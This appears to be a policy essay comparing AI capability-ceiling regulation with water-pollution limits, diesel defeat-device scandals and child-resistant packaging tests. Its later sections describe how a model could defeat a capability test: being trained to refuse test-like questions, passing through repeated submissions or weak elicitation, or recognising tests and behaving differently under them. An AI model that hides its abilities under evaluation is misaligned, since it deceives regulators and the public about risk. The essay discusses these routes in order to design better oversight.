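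The basic limits under the 1972 act depend on what treatment technology can do. EPA's *Industrial Effluent Guidelines* states that these limits do not depend on risk or on effects in the receiving water, so the agency doesn't have to prove how much harm each pollutant does in each river. Congress also kept standards for the rivers themselves, and where the basic limits leave a river too dirty to meet them, a permit must include stricter limits, whatever they cost.

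Houck reports that industrial pollution "plummeted" over the next 25 years. Pollution from city sewage also fell, although the systems served more than twice as many people. The act did much less about runoff from farms and streets, which doesn't come out of a pipe. By the 1990s, this runoff caused most of the pollution that states found.

### How EPA derives a limit

EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* describes how the agency sets limits on industrial wastewater. EPA studies an industry's processes, wastewater, treatment methods and finances, and identifies the best technology that the industry can afford. It then sets a numerical limit based on what that technology achieves, and state or federal officials write the limit into each plant's permit. The plant has to meet the limit but doesn't have to use the technology. EPA can't enforce a limit on a pollutant until there is an approved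 laboratory test for it.

One technology-based limit applies to selenium, which is toxic to fish, in wastewater from power-plant scrubbers. In 2015 EPA chose a reference technology that first uses chemicals to turn dissolved metals into solids and then uses bacteria to remove selenium. EPA's *Statistical Support Document* (2015) shows that the selenium limit was based on data from only two power plants, Allen and Belews Creek. The agency used the plants' own monitoring data and samples collected for its study. It excluded some readings, such as those taken while the equipment was starting up.

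EPA calculates a long-term average from these data and multiplies it by a variability factor, which allows for normal fluctuations at a well-run plant. For example, if the average were 10 micrograms per litre and the factor for a single day were 2.5, the daily limit would be 25. The factor for a monthly average is smaller because high and low days partly cancel out. From the real data, EPA calculated limits of 23 micrograms per litre for any one day and 12 for the monthly average.

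The permitted quantity is the concentration multiplied by the flow. A plant that discharges a million litres of scrubber wastewater a day could therefore release 23 grams of selenium on any one day:

1,000,000 litres × 23 micrograms per litre = 23 grams

The rule's reference technology also included a sulfide treatment that neither Allen nor Belews Creek used, so EPA took the arsenic and mercury limits from four other plants.

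EPA has since changed the reference technology twice. In 2017 it postponed the earliest compliance dates by two years so it could reconsider the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Steam Electric Power Generator Effluent Limitation Guidelines and Standards*. In 2019 it proposed relaxing the selenium limit so plants could use cheaper equipment. The 2015 and 2020 limits in the table come from LexBlog. The later requirements and deadlines come from *Effluent limitations guidelines representing the degree of effluent reduction attainable* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules, as of July 2026.

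| Rule | Selenium, daily / monthly (micrograms per litre) | Mercury, daily / monthly (nanograms per litre) | Latest date to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 23 / 12 | 788 / 356 | Replaced in 2020 |
| 2020 | 70 / 29 | 103 / 34 | End of 2025 |
| 2024 | No discharge | No discharge | End of 2034 |

EPA tripled the daily selenium limit in 2020 because it had chosen a different technology, not because of new evidence that selenium was less harmful. The same revision made the mercury limit more than seven times stricter. EPA's *Supplemental Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards* puts the extra cost of the 2024 rule, which also covers other kinds of wastewater, at $536 million to $1.1 billion a year. A technology-based limit is easy to enforce once it exists, but it can change with the government's view of what an industry can afford.

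### San Francisco v. EPA

River standards returned to court in *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), a US Supreme Court case. San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and stormwater together for about 250,000 residents, and in heavy rain it can release untreated sewage into the Pacific. In 2019 EPA added two conditions to the plant's permit without specifying what steps the city had to take to meet them. One prohibited any discharge that contributed to a violation of water quality standards, and the other prohibited any discharge that created pollution or a nuisance as defined by California law.

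The Court ruled 5–4 that EPA had no authority to impose such conditions. The act lets the agency add "any more stringent limitation" needed to meet water quality standards. In the majority opinion, Justice Alito interprets a "limitation" as a rule specifying what the discharger must do, which excludes conditions that only specify a result and leave the discharger to work out how to reach it. He compares the agency to teachers who must bring pupils up to a standard in mathematics and simply tell them to pass the test.

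Alito also argues that the conditions would be unfair. Under the act, a discharger that follows its permit is protected from penalties, but with these conditions a city could follow every specific instruction and still face enormous fines. In a separate case about San Francisco's other plant, the penalties sought were $10 billion. The act also has no method for dividing responsibility among dischargers that share a river, which Alito takes as further evidence that Congress abandoned the old approach in 1972.

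Justice Barrett, who wrote the dissent, replies that people often set limits by result, as when an airline limits the weight of a suitcase without telling passengers what to pack. She thinks the old law failed because the government could act only after the damage was done, and only through a very slow procedure. EPA said it used broad conditions when it lacked the information to write specific ones, and San Francisco had not updated its plan for overflows since 1991. If a condition was unreasonable in a particular case, the city could challenge it on that ground.

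Barrett's argument is convincing for Oceanside, where San Francisco was the only significant discharger, so nobody had to divide the blame. Alito's concern is more serious on a river with many dischargers. But Alito dismisses the information problem too quickly. His main answer is that EPA can refuse a permit until it gets the information it needs, but a city can't easily shut down its sewers.

In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025) struck the two conditions from the permit and returned it to EPA. Technology-based limits remain in force, but the ruling affects many other places, since EPA had issued thousands of such permits over several decades, according to Newsday. Morgan Lewis' *In Yet Another Decision Restricting EPA Authority* (2025) concludes that limits of the kind the court struck are now unenforceable. Sidley (2025), another law firm, expects regulators to write more specific conditions,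 which could make permits slower and more expensive to issue.

The case concerned the wording of one statute, so it would not prevent Congress from making AI developers responsible for results. The practical objections would still apply.

### Treating capability as the discharge

Harm from a misused AI model is like the condition of a river, and the model's tested capability is like a factory's discharge. After an attack, investigators might find that the attacker had used three models, a search engine and a textbook. They would have as much trouble assigning responsibility as the officials on the river with ten factories. Under a law against releasing any model that "contributes to" an attack, developers also couldn't be sure whether they were complying until after the harm. With a test before release, they can find out while they can still change the model.

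Gaps in coverage matter much more in AI than in water pollution, which limits the analogy. Pollution adds up, so a river becomes much cleaner if nine factories out of ten treat their waste. But an attacker needs only one capable model, so the public gains little if nine developers comply and the tenth publishes an equally capable model without safeguards.

The AI equivalent of runoff is whatever people add to a model after release, through fine-tuning or in the prompt. A limit applied at release covers these additions only if the test includes them.

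A hybrid modeled on water law would set a ceiling based on the best available safeguard. The clause below is another illustration, not taken from any bill.

> *The derived ceiling.* A developer shall not release a general-purpose AI model that scores above the reference score for its class on the designated test. The regulator shall base the reference score on the best safeguard that developers have demonstrated and that developers in the class can afford, and shall review that score every year. No reference score may exceed level L. A developer may use any method to comply.

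A class here means models of similar general ability. Without classes, a regulator could mistake a weak model for a well-protected one. The EPA dealt with a similar problem by comparing its limits with measurements of the untreated wastewater. For AI, the equivalent measurement is the score of an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues can be used to calculate an example limit. With the answer options hidden, their strongly filtered model scored 24.4 percent on WMDP-Bio and their weakly filtered model scored 26.8 percent, an average of 25.6 percent. If the official test had 400 similar questions, a model with a true score of 25.6 percent would sometimes score higher by chance, so the ceiling would have to be about 29 percent for it to pass roughly 95 percent of the time. The unfiltered model, which scored 36.3 percent, would fail.

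In section 3, the regulator knows the danger point and sets the ceiling a margin below it, so that few dangerous models pass by chance. A regulator who starts from a reference technology instead sets the ceiling a margin above the technology's average result, as EPA does, so that well-protected models rarely fail by chance.

The derived ceiling has two advantages over the earlier clauses. Developers could use the newer methods in section 2 that the filtering rule would forbid because they train on hazardous text. The regulator could also set a useful limit before experts agree on how much capability is dangerous, just as EPA could limit selenium without studying every river.

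The main disadvantage is that the best available safeguard may not be good enough. After Moonshot's filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81 percent of the company's exploit tasks. If that were the lowest score for a model of its class, the ceiling derived from it for hacking would be at least 81 percent. *Frequent Questions*, an archived EPA page, explains that when a whole industry performs badly, the agency can base the limit on technology from another industry. An AI regulator could try this too, but a filter that works for virology may do little against hacking.

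This is why the clause includes level L. It serves the same purpose as the Clean Water Act's stricter river-based limits, which apply when ordinary treatment isn't enough. Experts would still have to decide what level is dangerous, but the derived ceiling could take effect immediately, with a provisional L that is lowered as the evidence improves. Open-weight models should meet both limits after fine-tuning.

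### Who supplies the measurements

EPA based its selenium limit on data from two plants, and its data on an alternative technology, evaporating the wastewater, came from one plant in Brindisi, Italy. An AI regulator would probably start with a similarly small sample. O'Brien's team has published detailed results, but for models much smaller than those on the market. Large developers have more relevant results but disclose little about their filters.

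These developers would also have reasons to influence the reference score. A company with an excellent safeguard might hide it so that it would not have to match that result with every future model, or it might promote a safeguard that its rivals could not afford. The regulator would therefore need the power to demand results from every large developer, and staff who could repeat the important tests. It would also have to publish its reasons for excluding any result, as EPA did with its wastewater data.

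The regulator should also be careful about combining results from different developers. One might have the best filter and another the best training method against fine-tuning, but nobody would know how well the two work together until someone tried them on the same model. EPA could reasonably assume that a chemical treatment would remove about as much mercury at one power plant as at another, but researchers understand much less about how AI safeguards interact. In O'Brien's experiments, for example, adding false biology to a filtered corpus gave no clear benefit.

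### How often to revise the score

The Clean Water Act requires EPA to review its limits every year and publish a plan every other year, but it took the agency five years to replace the 2015 rule for scrubber wastewater and another four to replace the 2020 rule. Because of the delays, some plants did not have to meet any national selenium limit until the end of 2025. In AI, by contrast, less than six months passed between O'Brien's document filter and Rathi and Radford's token filter.

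A legislature could shorten the process by putting only the duty, the method of calculation and level L in the statute, and letting the regulator update the reference score. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) similarly considers how specific AI safety rules should be in legislation, in regulation and in voluntary standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommends that governments involve AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives in continually refining safety standards. Involving these groups would be useful for choosing the test, but it might be too slow for every change in the reference score.

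The law should also restrict how the regulator can change the reference score. A regulator might raise the score after lobbying over costs. A later government can tighten a wastewater limit that was relaxed, but nobody can recall model weights that a developer released while the score was higher. The law should let the regulator lower the score quickly but require a public hearing and new evidence before raising it. Developers would also need some notice before the score is lowered, because they may have been training a model for months. The Clean Water Act provided notice by setting deadlines for progressively stricter limits, as the US Supreme Court explained in a 1977 case about chemical manufacturers.

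### Whether small developers can comply

Filtering is cheap, and developers could share a classifier instead of each building their own. Testing is harder for a small company to afford, because a fine-tuning test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss costs about as much for a small company as for a large one. If the government paid for the tests or ran them itself, small developers could probably meet the same capability limit as everyone else.

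The alternative is to exempt small companies. Under the scrubber-wastewater rules, generating units of 50 megawatts or less are exempt from the selenium limit and have to meet only a limit on suspended solids. This is reasonable for power plants, because a small unit produces less wastewater. But a small AI company can download a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, train it further and release the result. An exemption should therefore depend on what the finished model can do, including any abilities it inherited from an earlier model, not on the company's size or how much it spent on training.

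## Diesel engines and the defeated test

The ceiling rule and the derived ceiling both depend on a test that predicts how a product will behave after testing. Limits on diesel exhaust also depended on such a test, and twice in about twenty years American regulators found that engines that met the limit in the laboratory exceeded it on the road.

Both cases concern nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog and fine particles. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that adjusting a diesel engine for better fuel economy makes it produce more NOx. A manufacturer can therefore give its customers better mileage by letting emissions rise when nobody is measuring them.

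### A city test for highway trucks

In the 1990s a new heavy truck engine had to pass the Federal Test Procedure, a laboratory test lasting about 20 minutes. Technicians connected the engine to a dynamometer, a machine that supplies resistance, and ran it through a fixed sequence of speeds and loads. The sequence represents how trucks and buses drive in and around American cities, according to DieselNet's *Heavy-Duty FTP Transient Cycle*, but long-distance trucks spend much of their time cruising on highways.

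DieselNet's *USA*, a history of the truck standards, describes how the manufacturers' software switched the engine during steady cruising to a mode that used less fuel and produced more NOx. Margo Oge, who ran EPA's office for vehicle emissions, explains in Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* that the software responded to timing, speed and temperature. It therefore did not have to identify the test itself. An engine stayed within the limit in conditions similar to the test, but its NOx doubled or tripled in other conditions.

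Oge says EPA found out in 1997, after one company's engine failed a test and the company had to let the agency examine the engine. EPA ran tougher laboratory tests than usual and measured trucks on the road with portable devices called "rovers". It then found the same practice at other companies.

Seven manufacturers, with 95 percent of the American market, settled in October 1998. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) estimates that they had sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted 1.3 million tons of excess NOx in 1998 alone. The extra pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, or about $64 per engine. They also agreed to spend over $850 million on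 cleaner engines, repairs and testing, and $109.5 million on projects to reduce NOx.

The manufacturers denied cheating. They said EPA had known for years how the electronic controls worked and had approved the test procedure, which Oge disputed. They said they settled because a court fight would have taken years and EPA was giving them only temporary permission to build engines. No court decided who was right. The dispute matters to anyone drafting a ceiling rule because a firm that has optimised its product for a published test can always argue that it did what the regulator asked.

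### Volkswagen's two modes

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel car engine for new American limits, which allowed less than a tenth of the NOx that earlier limits had allowed. They decided they could not meet the new limits and still attract enough buyers, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Instead they wrote software to recognise the official test.

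This was possible because regulators published the driving cycles and ran them indoors, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. The software tracked steering-wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these readings matched a test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the software weakened them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the limit.

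Around 2012 some of the cars developed hardware faults, and engineers suspected that the low-emission mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. So in 2014 they changed the software to start every car in road mode and switch to low-emission mode only when it detected a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel angle to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen installed the new software in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

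American carmakers had to retest vehicles after selling them, and EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory, but neither programme found the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, found it while investigating high emissions from diesel cars in Europe. It suspected that European tests were weaker than American ones, so it paid West Virginia University to measure three diesels in the United States.

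The university's researchers attached portable instruments, about the size of a couple of shoeboxes (WVU Today, 2015), and drove the cars around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers at a Californian government laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on the road except in hilly country, so the standard could be met.

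The researchers had this equipment partly because of the truck engines. The same university laboratory had built the first mobile system for measuring diesel exhaust in the late 1990s, for work on heavy-duty engines. *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* (Kappanna, 2015) links the growing interest in such systems to the 1998 settlements.

Volkswagen spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations before admitting the truth in September 2015. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies. Its $2.8 billion criminal fine, $1.5 billion in civil penalties and two earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion total $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars it had sold in the United States. The truck-engine makers' total bill had been roughly $800 per engine. In Europe, where Volkswagen had sold far more of these cars, no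 member state had by early 2019 penalised a manufacturer for breaking the vehicle-approval rules, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

### Moving the test onto the road

The 1998 settlements added a "not-to-exceed" test for trucks. It has no fixed cycle, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for a particular 20-minute test. Emissions, averaged over at least 30 seconds, have to stay below a somewhat higher limit during any driving within a broad range of speeds and loads. Inspectors can measure them on a working truck.

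However, the test excluded low loads and periods when the exhaust system was too cool for its NOx controls to work. DieselNet's *NTE (Not-To-Exceed) Testing* reports that less than 10 percent of typical driving data counted in the test. Low-load operation, which the test mostly excluded, could produce more than half of a truck's NOx emissions in a workday. EPA replaced the test with a broader one for engines from model year 2027, nearly thirty years after the settlements.

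For cars, EPA acted within a week of accusing Volkswagen. In a short letter to manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) warned them to expect extra tests that could use any driving conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use. EPA would not describe these tests. "They don't need to know," said Christopher Grundler, the official in charge, according to Good Morning America.

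The European Union introduced a compulsory road test that uses portable instruments to measure emissions in town, country and motorway traffic. Earlier diesel cars built to the same Euro 6 standard had emitted about 450 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, against a laboratory limit of 80. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had passed the road test's temporary limit of 168, mainly because manufacturers had fitted better exhaust treatment. The auditors warn that the road test doesn't cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7°C, so manufacturers could optimise for the conditions it does cover.

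### Coglianese's critique

Cary Coglianese, whose classification of rules appears in section 1, argues more generally in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that the reasons for preferring performance standards are still mostly theoretical, with little research on how they work in practice. His summary of the article in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, describes four weaknesses. First, flexible rules do not prevent conflict, and both companies and environmental groups have often sued EPA over its emission limits. Second, firms can cheat. Third, they can "teach to the test", meeting the letter of a standard in whatever way suits them best. Fourth, a standard aimed at a single goal can damage others, as when airbags that protected a dummy the size of an average man killed children.

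Official figures for carbon dioxide in Europe show how much firms can gain by optimising for a test. Average emissions from new cars fell by almost 31 percent in the laboratory between 2001 and 2016, but by about 9 percent on the road. Some manufacturers lowered their test results without needing a hidden switch, by taking advantage of loose rules on matters such as tyre pressure, vehicle weight and whether the alternator was connected.

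Coglianese does not want governments to abandon performance standards. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, he concludes that the approach "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured". He acknowledges that other kinds of rules can also suffer from fraud, conflict and narrow goals, but thinks performance standards may make these problems more likely.

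The Volkswagen case is weaker evidence for requiring a method than it first appears. Both Volkswagens that failed on the road had NOx-reducing equipment in the exhaust, one a trap and the other a catalyst that uses urea. The fraud was in the software that turned this equipment down, so an inspector enforcing a rule that required the equipment would have found it in place.

There is still a good case for performance standards. American presidents of both parties have favoured them, because firms know their own products best and one compulsory solution may not suit them all. In a paper for the Mercatus Center, Montgomery and McLaughlin use examples from railways and aviation to show how agencies can replace design standards with performance standards. The European road test also supports the case for performance standards, since the government got much cleaner diesels by improving the measurement,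 without having to choose a catalyst.

### How a capability test could fail

A capability ceiling would reverse the usual incentive in AI testing. Developers normally want high scores, which they can advertise. Under a ceiling, they would want a low score on the designated test but a capable product afterwards, and they could get both without outright fraud.

One way to defeat the test is to train a model to refuse, or answer wrongly, any question that resembles the official ones. The model would still have the knowledge, as did the models whose "circuit breaking" O'Brien and colleagues undid by fine-tuning them on Wikipedia articles.

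Repeated testing can have a similar effect even if nobody means to cheat. In the example in section 3, a ceiling of about 41 tasks out of 100 gives a 95 percent chance of stopping a model that can really solve half of them. Suppose the developer submits ten slightly different builds of that model. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40

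or 40 percent. Similar builds would probably give similar results, which lowers the figure, but a regulator should still count the failed attempts.

Weak elicitation is the closest equivalent of overinflated tyres. A developer that runs its own test decides how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how long to fine-tune it. Each choice might be defensible, but together they could lower the score considerably.

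The developer could also change the model after it passes. Volkswagen used a routine software update to improve its cheating, and AI companies update the models on their own servers far more often than carmakers update cars. Even an update meant only to improve general reasoning could raise a dangerous ability. The ceiling rule in section 1 applies to release, so it would also have to require retesting after any substantial change.

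Finally, the model itself may behave differently during a test. The International AI Safety Report found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

This last possibility has no parallel in the diesel cases. Volkswagen's engineers decided to write the switch, argued about it at a meeting and explained it to managers, so prosecutors had people to charge and documents to collect. A language model could acquire a similar switch in training without anyone intending it, and its developer might be as unaware of it as the regulator. The switch would also be much harder to find. An expert with the source code of an engine controller can look for the instruction that changes modes, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights in that way.

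### Making evasion harder

Secret tests are the most obvious remedy. A regulator could publish the ceiling and the kind of ability it measures, which developers need to know, but keep the questions to itself. It could also use the method that exposed Volkswagen, which was to measure the same product twice in different conditions. Suppose the regulator writes 800 questions, splits them at random, publishes 400 and keeps the rest secret. A model scores 25 percent on the published half and 35 percent on the secret half. The standard error of the difference is

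√[(0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 400] ≈ 0.032

so a gap of 10 points is about three standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer has probably trained to the published questions.

This comparison would not expose a model that detects that both halves are a test. To catch such a model, the regulator would have to disguise its questions as ordinary work, which is difficult because a request for help with a pathogen looks suspicious in any context. Fine-tuning the model on the subject before testing it is probably a better check, since this trains the model to use whatever ability it has. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because a developer can record any that testers send to a closed model on its own servers. The regulator therefore needs either its own copy of the model or a new set of questions each time.

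Independent testers help less if they follow a predictable routine. Yacobucci points out that Europe relied more than the United States on government testing before sale, and those tests missed Volkswagen's software too. The West Virginia researchers succeeded because their test was unusual, and they didn't need the company's permission to run it. Anyone can likewise test an open-weight model without permission. For closed models, the law would have to give outside researchers access, much as the EU now makes carmakers disclose the data that third parties need for their own tests. The European auditors doubt that many groups will be able to afford those tests.

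Testing after release is useful only if the regulator can act on the results. Grundler told a European Parliament committee that tests on cars in use had to come with the authority to enforce the rules (Fortune, 2016). For AI, enforcement comes too late once a developer has published the weights. Even for cars, acting late had poor results. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million vehicles in Europe, but the limited data suggest that this had little effect on NOx emissions.

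A ban on defeat devices, the legal term for equipment that disables emission controls, lets regulators punish evasion but does not help them detect it. The United States has had such a ban for decades, and EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking it as early as 1973. Cummins, one of the companies that settled in 1998, agreed in 2023, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices in pickup trucks (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Cummins Agrees to Pay Record-Setting Emissions Penalty*, 2023).

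Proving that a device is illegal can also be hard. In July 2026, after a trial about 20 sample vehicles, the High Court in London rejected most of the main allegations against five carmakers but found some faults, according to Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. In October the court refused permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), but the owners' lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly.

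Since 2016 the EU has made violations easier to prove by requiring manufacturers to declare every strategy their software uses to adjust emission controls. Failing to declare one is itself a breach. An AI law could similarly require developers to declare any training or added component that changes how a model handles weapons-related questions, so that testers could try to remove it. The law should also let a regulator block a model that behaves differently under test, even if nobody intended it, because the danger to the public is the same. Fines could still depend on intent.

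Whistleblowers could reveal deliberate evasion much sooner. Several people inside Volkswagen knew about the software for years before outsiders found it. An AI company's staff would also know if managers had chosen a weak test or discarded a bad result, and a law could protect and reward those who reported it. Such a law would not help if a model had learned to recognise tests without anyone noticing.

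### Auditing a filter

A filtering rule avoids some of these problems, because a collection of documents cannot behave differently when someone inspects it. But it would be easier for a dishonest developer to break the rule undetected. The West Virginia researchers could test a car by driving it on the road, whereas nobody outside an AI company can examine its training corpus unless the company allows it or the law requires it.

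The developer could have an excellent filter but run it with a lax threshold, much as Volkswagen installed emissions controls and turned them down. The developer could also show the auditor a clean corpus and train on a different one, or reintroduce hazardous text after pretraining.

To rule this out, an auditor would need the filter and its settings, samples of what it kept and removed, a complete record of the data used at every stage of training, and evidence that this record belonged to the released model. To provide that evidence, the developer could log a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code that changes if the data changes) for each batch of data and save the weights at regular intervals. The auditor could then choose a stretch of training at random, repeat it from the saved weights on the logged data, and check that the result closely matched the next saved version. Small numerical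 differences in large training runs would prevent an exact match. Somebody would also have to pay for the computing.

Measuring a filter's miss rate is harder than confirming that the filter ran. In the invented corpus from section 1, 100,000 of 500 million documents are hazardous. The table shows how many hazardous documents an auditor could expect to find in two random samples of the filtered corpus. In the last row, the auditor instead secretly plants 400 hazardous documents in the raw data and counts how many get through the filter.

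| Audit | Filter misses 5% | Filter misses 10% | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 15,000 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Random sample of 1 million | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 400 planted documents | 20 | 40 | 400 |

The smaller sample has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one hazardous document if the developer never ran a filter, but it can't show whether a filter is good or mediocre. The larger sample roughly can, but experts would have to judge a million documents. Searching for suspicious terms first could reduce the work, but the search might miss the same documents the filter missed.

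Planting documents is much cheaper and more precise, but they would have to resemble real web pages, since Anthropic's filters performed differently on real pages than on AI-written examples. The developer would also have to be unable to recognise them. Otherwise it could remove those 400 and leave everything else, and the audit would have the same weakness as the diesel test.

An auditor should therefore compare the filter's results with the model's performance on weapons questions. If the documents indicate thorough filtering, but a little fine-tuning on harmless text makes the model answer those questions as well as an unfiltered one, the developer may have trained on something it did not disclose. The model may also have derived the answers from ordinary science, so the regulator would have to investigate before accusing the developer.

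## Product safety tests

American regulators rely on tests with real children because no instrument can measure how hard a medicine bottle is for a small child to open. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 covers medicines and other household products that could poison a child. Their packaging has to be hard for children under five to open but not for normal adults. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which administers the Act, specifies the test in great detail but lets manufacturers design the packaging.

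### The child panel and the adult panel

CPSC's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) describes a test in which pairs of children aged 42 to 51 months sit in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. The tester gives each child a package and says, "Please try to open this for me." If either child has failed after five minutes, the tester opens another package in front of them without explaining how. The tester also tells any child who has not tried using their teeth that they may. The pair then get five more minutes. At the end, the tester warns them never to open such packages when alone.

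According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, a package passes if at least 85 percent of the children fail to open it in the first five minutes and at least 80 percent fail over the full ten. Testers start with 50 children and, if the result is unclear, add 50 more at a time, up to a total of 200. On the five-minute measure, three or fewer openings among the first 50 children is a pass, 11 or more is a fail, and four to 10 is unclear. If the children's results are independent, a package that 15 percent of children can open in five minutes has about a 5 percent chance of passing with the first 50 and a 12 percent chance of failing.

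The package also has to pass a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. Each adult gets five minutes to open and close one package, then one minute to do the same with an identical one. At least 90 must succeed.

Until the 1990s the adults in the test were aged 18 to 45, and packages that they could open but disliked still passed. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) reports that between 22 and 64 percent of 800 people in this age group found typical packages difficult, depending on the type. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a cap off, and 42 percent of them blamed the difficulty of using it. Others had moved the contents to another container or fitted an ordinary cap. So even a cap that no child in the test could open could fail to protect children at home, because adults might not use it.

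The table shows the percentage of adults who could use the two hardest packages in CPSC's earlier tests.

| Age of panel | First package | Second package |
|---|---|---|
| 18–45 | 95.3 | 92.5 |
| 51–70 | 79.8 | 76.8 |
| 61–75 | 76.3 | 76.0 |

Both packages met the 90 percent requirement with younger adults and failed it badly with older ones, so CPSC could eliminate them by changing the test panel without changing the pass mark. The agency outlined its concerns in 1983, but manufacturers did not have to pass the new adult test until January 1998. Some commenters argued that older people were not the "normal adults" in the Act. Another wanted to exclude anyone who gave up within two minutes. CPSC refused, because people who give up during a test probably give up at home too.

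### Deaths prevented and parents' behaviour

CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) estimates that child-resistant packaging for aspirin and oral prescription medicines may have saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. CPSC staff calculated that the death rate was up to 45 percent lower than expected without the packaging. In a later study of prescription drugs alone, CPSC researcher Gregory Rodgers credited the packaging with a 45 percent fall in annual deaths and about 460 lives saved since 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996). *Chasing red herrings* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2018) reports a more recent CPSC staff total of over 900 lives saved across all products.

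These estimates all come from the agency that wrote the rules. The economist Viscusi, however, in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, and a rise in poisonings from related products without them. He blamed a "lulling effect", in which parents who trusted the caps became less careful, for instance by leaving them off. But he conceded that he could not separate the effect of the regulation from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

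Viscusi's finding is about poisonings, while the agency's estimates are about deaths, so both could be right. A safety cap mainly delays a child. If a parent arrives after the child has swallowed two tablets instead of twenty, the incident still counts as a poisoning, but the child will probably survive.

Viscusi himself later found that a similar rule had worked. Since 1994 CPSC has required disposable lighters to pass a test with children. Viscusi and Dalafave (2022), in *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations*, estimate that this reduced injuries to the youngest children by 71 percent. In an earlier field trial in 200 homes, parents became less concerned about safety after getting child-resistant lighters, but only 5 percent of the children could operate those lighters, compared with 38 percent for ordinary ones. People do seem to worry less when they have a safety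 device, but a strong enough device can still reduce injuries overall.

A better cap doesn't help once the medicine is out of the bottle. In *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues studied 4,496 calls to five American poison centres in 2017. In 51.5 percent of the cases involving prescription medicines, someone had already taken the medicine out of its original packaging. People often did this to remember a dose, and when they used another container, it was usually a pill organiser.

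The same thing could happen with AI safeguards. A synthetic DNA supplier might check its orders less carefully if it believed that every legal model was harmless. A regulator should therefore avoid calling a model that scores below level L "safe", just as it should avoid calling a cap that 15 percent of children can open "childproof".

### Panels for AI models

The trials in section 3 that measure whether a model helps novices also test people using a product, and their designers could learn from how CPSC chooses its test panel. Agarwal and colleagues found that 71.6 percent of their cases involved children aged two or under. But CPSC tests children of about four, presumably because they are stronger and more capable than younger children, so its results include a margin of safety.

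An AI regulator could similarly recruit biology students instead of novices. More of them would succeed, so the trial could be smaller. If a model doubled the success rate from 30 to 60 percent, a trial with about 40 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 430 per group in the example with novices in section 3.

However, a pass would be less reassuring for a model than for a bottle. If a four-year-old can't open a cap, a two-year-old almost certainly can't either, but a model that adds little to what a biology student already knows might still help a novice a lot. The regulator could test models with students to find dangerous ones quickly, but it would need to test a model with novices before approving it.

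Repeat participants can also bias both kinds of test. CPSC worries that people who failed before will not come back, leaving a panel unusually good at opening packages. It therefore recommends against using the same defined group more than three or four times a year. In an AI trial, people who had learned the laboratory tasks in an earlier trial would succeed more often without a model, which would make the model look less useful than it is.

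The ceiling rule in section 1 has no equivalent of the adult test. A developer could comply by making a model useless for biology, and legitimate researchers might then get around the safeguard, as people did with difficult caps. The easiest way would be to download a model with no filtering. A legislature could prevent this by also requiring a minimum success rate for working biologists on ordinary tasks. The panel of biologists would need to include virologists and vaccine researchers, since a filter that barely affects a model's general ability could still keep the model from helping people who work close to the forbidden subject.

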